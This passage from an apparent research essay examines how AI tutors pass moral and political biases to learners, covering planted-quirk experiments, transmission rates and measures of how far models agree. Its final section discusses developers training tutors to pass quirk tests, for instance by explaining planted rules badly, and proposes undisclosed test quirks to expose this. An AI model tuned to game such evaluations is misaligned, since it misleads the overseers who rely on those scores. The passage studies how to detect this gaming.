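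In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared a model's instructed views with its own. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told it to maintain the opposite, or gave it no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

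Compared with the control group, people who talked to the uninstructed model moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When the model was told to take that side, the shift was 0.96 points. When it was told to take the other side, people moved 0.38 points towards "too far". A short instruction therefore had at least as much influence as the model's own slant. But we can't compare transmission rates, because nobody measured how strongly the uninstructed model leaned. Participants also answered the same question they had just discussed, so the study didn't test whether the influence transferred to other questions.

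The model argued less well against its own slant. In the "too far" conversations it hedged more and offered evidence 88% of the time, compared with 98% in the "not far enough" ones. When participants disagreed with its assigned position, it engaged with their reasons 24.5% of the time in the "too far" group and 82.7% in the "not far enough" group. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". A tutor with the morning rule would have the same difficulty finding good arguments. The transmission rate corrects for how closely the tutor's ratings follow the rule, but not for how well it argues.

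A real bias is also likely to affect many answers. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, each model's mix of reasoning styles was almost the same across six very different dilemmas. A learner may see such a habit hundreds of times without any single answer looking odd enough to reject. But she may also find a faint pattern harder to pick up than a rule her tutor mentions in every case. This difference could therefore move the estimate either way.

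A short experiment probably underestimates how much bias people absorb over time, since people in Glickman and Sharot's moving-dots task absorbed more of it over more trials. Someone who consults a chatbot for a year has far more exposure, though friends can also disagree with her during that time.

Existing opinions have the opposite effect. Few people have thought about whether mornings matter, but most have held views about loyalty since childhood. The people who learned to choose hostages by counting dots followed their rule much less when it conflicted with saving more lives. Results from a planted quirk that conflicts with no existing opinion may therefore overstate how easily a tutor could change convictions.

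Unlike a planted quirk, a model's own slant may differ from learner to learner. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models' political stances shift towards the position a user's wording conveys. A tutor that did this with moral questions could make strict learners stricter and lenient learners more lenient without changing the group's average rating. To detect this, experimenters would have to look for a wider spread of ratings.

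A null result with an odd quirk is weak evidence that people resist a tutor's real biases. A positive result is stronger evidence that they can absorb views without good reasons, but it doesn't show how much of a real bias they would absorb.

### Calibrating the estimate

Experimenters could narrow this gap by combining the graded series of quirks with repeated lessons. Groups would differ in how plausible their rules are and in how many weekly lessons they take, for example one, four or 12.

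| Rule | Plausibility of the tutor's reasons (0 to 10) | Transmission rate after 1 lesson | After 4 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's surname | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Morning | 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Wrongdoer had met the victim | 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Suppose outside raters give the tutor's reasons for discounting loyalty a rating of 4, halfway between those of the last two rules. The predicted transmission rate is then 0.14 after one lesson and 0.30 after 12. If the tutor rates disloyal acts 1 point more leniently than the public does, its learners should become 0.30 points more lenient after 12 lessons. An experimenter who had tested only the surname rule, in a single lesson, would have predicted a shift of 0.02 points.

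Other groups could see the same number of examples of a rule scattered among many more cases, to test whether people absorb a diluted quirk as readily as a concentrated one. Predicting the effects of a year of use would still be guesswork, and longer experiments would delay the debriefing.

The calibration also needs a direct check, because planted quirks differ from natural biases in more than plausibility. The experimenters could find two tutors whose own views on loyalty differ measurably, randomly assign learners to them without planting anything, and see whether the learners diverge by the predicted amount. If they don't, the graded series is a poor guide to natural biases.

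### A bias that every tutor shares

The absorption formula uses only the difference between the two tutors' learners, so a bias that moved both groups equally would not appear in the result. In the feminism experiment, for example, the two instructed groups shifted by 0.38 and −0.96 points relative to the control group. Half the difference between them is 0.67 points, and their midpoint is −0.29. Because the shifts are relative to the control group, the midpoint is not a lean that participants already had. It is close to the −0.37 that the uninstructed model produced, which suggests that the model's own slant affected both groups. A researcher who compared only those two groups would have missed this slant. Adding untutored people reveals the shift but does not show whether it is a bias or an improvement.

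Tutors from different companies would avoid this problem if their biases differed. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar models' slants are on political issues. The researchers extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages people had sent to chatbots. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively. Combining every wording with every template gives 2.49 million prompts, of which they used a sample of 636,000.

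They gave these to eight models from four families, and a language model classified the answers on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. When the issues were worded neutrally, every model took the same stance in at least half of its answers on over 70% of them. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 its usual stance was for or against rather than balanced.

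To compare two models, Röttger and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions of stances, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Even the least similar pair had an average divergence of only 0.02 across the issues. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more neutral or favourable than the others. On 20 issues with data on American voters, all the models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

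Two models with a divergence of 0.02 can still differ noticeably. Their divergence would be about that size if one argued for a policy in 58% of its answers, the other did so in 42%, and both argued against it in the rest. But at a transmission rate of 0.20, that 16-point difference between tutors would produce a difference of only about 3 points between their learners, which few experiments could detect.

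### Do models agree on moral questions?

Recent measurements suggest that models also agree on many moral questions, though some of the figures overstate the agreement. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option reflected a different value, such as security or benevolence. They then counted how often ten American and Chinese models chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

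That contrast is partly a result of averaging. Most models answered 15,000 questions in five wordings each, while each of the 47 people answered about 110, so the human profiles contain more noise. When Huang and colleagues averaged the people's choices, the result correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. Two models can also match in how often they choose each value but choose different actions in a given case.

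Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show the problem with averages. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated a principle such as loyalty or sanctity. After averaging, four of the models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate question sets. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.

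This sensitivity to order is an arbitrary quirk that nobody planted. A learner could hardly absorb it as a rule, because she sees only one order at a time, but she could remember a verdict that depended on how she phrased her question. Wasson and colleagues measured the models' choices before the models wrote any reasoning, so a tutor that reasons first may be less sensitive to order.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares answers case by case. On 500 short moral questions, three leading models agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for human annotators. The gap was wider for the reasons they chose from a list of ten moral principles, such as harm or gratitude, when judging everyday acts. The average overlap between two models' choices was 0.687, where 1 means identical lists, compared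 with 0.420 between two people and 0.350 between a person and a model. Learners with tutors from different companies might therefore hear much the same considerations, even when the tutors' verdicts differ.

Shared training material may be one cause. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) offers this explanation for a similar pattern in ratings of classroom teaching, where models agreed more with one another than with expert observers.

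### Finding tutors that differ more

Models differ in what they will help people do. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Benedict Brady's benchmark Philosophy Bench gave models 100 ethically difficult requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. These two might make good contrasting tutors, but experimenters should first compare their verdicts on the test cases, because a model that refuses to write a lie and one that writes it may give the same answer when asked whether lying is wrong.

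Training on different material could produce larger contrasts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models were generally more receptive to left-leaning users, and that adapting them on different political material could change this substantially. The pre-1930 model is a more extreme example, though experimenters would need tutors matched in fluency and general ability.

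Human tutors could also disagree more widely, especially if experimenters recruited them from different religious and philosophical traditions. The tutors could write explanations for the same chatbot interface to deliver, so that differences in warmth and patience don't confound the result. The experiment would still miss any bias that all the tutors share, and people alive today may share some that none of them would think to question.

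### When absorbing a quirk is reasonable

It can be reasonable for a learner to absorb a tutor's views. People rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they can't follow, and a generally reliable adviser's surprising opinion is some evidence that the opinion is true. A learner who gave it no weight would be assuming she could never be wrong about what seemed obvious to her.

Suppose she starts out 3% confident that wrongs done in the morning are worse. Her tutor has been right nine times in ten when she could check, and she assumes that it is equally reliable about mornings. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after hearing its view should be

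$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.03}{0.9 \times 0.03 + 0.1 \times 0.97} \approx 0.22$$

If the rule would justify a 2-point difference in ratings, her ratings should now differ by about 0.44 points, up from 0.06. That increase is a transmission rate of about 0.19, almost the same as the 0.20 in the constructed experiment. The apparent uncritical copying could therefore be a sensible response to a trusted source.

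The calculation depends on how reliable she assumes the tutor is. A strange verdict with a weak reason behind it is also evidence that the tutor has made a mistake on this point. If the tutor is only twice as likely to endorse the morning rule when it is true as when it is false, her confidence should rise to about 6%, which gives a transmission rate of 0.03.

It is also unclear how much people should trust chatbots in general. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes research on two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose judgments of concrete cases were almost unrelated to the abstract values they endorsed. Learners can check a tutor's facts and its verdicts on clear cases, but they have no answer key for hard cases either.

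Even if her trust is justified, the learner is deferring to her tutor. Her new confidence comes from her beliefs about the tutor, not from anything she has noticed about mornings, so she has a verdict without the understanding that Hills describes. Deferring may be a good way to make a decision, but it doesn't show that she has become a better judge.

Experimenters could test for deference by truthfully telling a random half of the learners that the tutor was built with at least one baseless rule, without saying which. Learners who had relied on the tutor's authority should then give less weight to everything it taught them. Those who understood why a lie is worse when it discourages the victim from checking would have no reason to stop believing it. If learners kept the planted quirk after the warning, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might be acting out of habit or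 might think the tutor's argument was sound.

### Learning something and absorbing the quirk

Learners may absorb a quirk and improve at the same time. For example, a learner might learn both the distinction about lies and the rule about mornings. Learning the rule doesn't cancel learning the distinction, and experimenters shouldn't subtract one from the other, because without an answer key they have no common unit for measuring the two.

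Researchers can still compare how often learners adopt the morning rule and the distinction about lies. If the rates are the same, any improvement depended on the tutor having good ideas. A favourable result would then apply only to that version of the tutor, and a developer's next update could reverse it.

### Tutors trained to pass the test

If planted-quirk tests became a standard check on AI tutors, developers would have a reason to train for them. Some tests of political slant have published designs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how OpenAI writes each of roughly 500 prompts in five slanted versions, while Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts. A developer who knows a test's format can raise a model's score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

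Some ways of training a tutor for a quirk test would be useful. Training it to ask learners for their own reasons and present strong objections to its verdicts might reduce the influence of both its planted quirks and its real biases. But a developer could get the same score by training the tutor to explain planted rules badly, or to warn learners that the time of day is irrelevant. Learners might not notice, since in the experiment on feminism, people rated the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, even though its arguments for one side were more evasive.

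An independent tester could make it harder to train a tutor to the test by using undisclosed quirks and replacing them regularly. Suppose a tutor's transmission rate is 0.05 for published quirks and 0.15 for undisclosed ones of similar plausibility and strength. The difference would suggest that its training had targeted the published quirks. The undisclosed quirks should also vary in form, since a developer could train a tutor to undermine all rules of one form, such as those in which an irrelevant detail makes a wrong worse. Some could instead concern exceptions or the order in which two people's claims count.

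If the rules are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are harmless or whether this year's are as easy to absorb as last year's. An ethics board could review each rule before use, and the tester could publish it after retiring it. Reusing a few secret rules each year would allow comparisons over time. The tester should also repeat the check with unplanted differences between tutors, because a developer can train a tutor to suppress all arbitrary rules without changing its view of loyalty.
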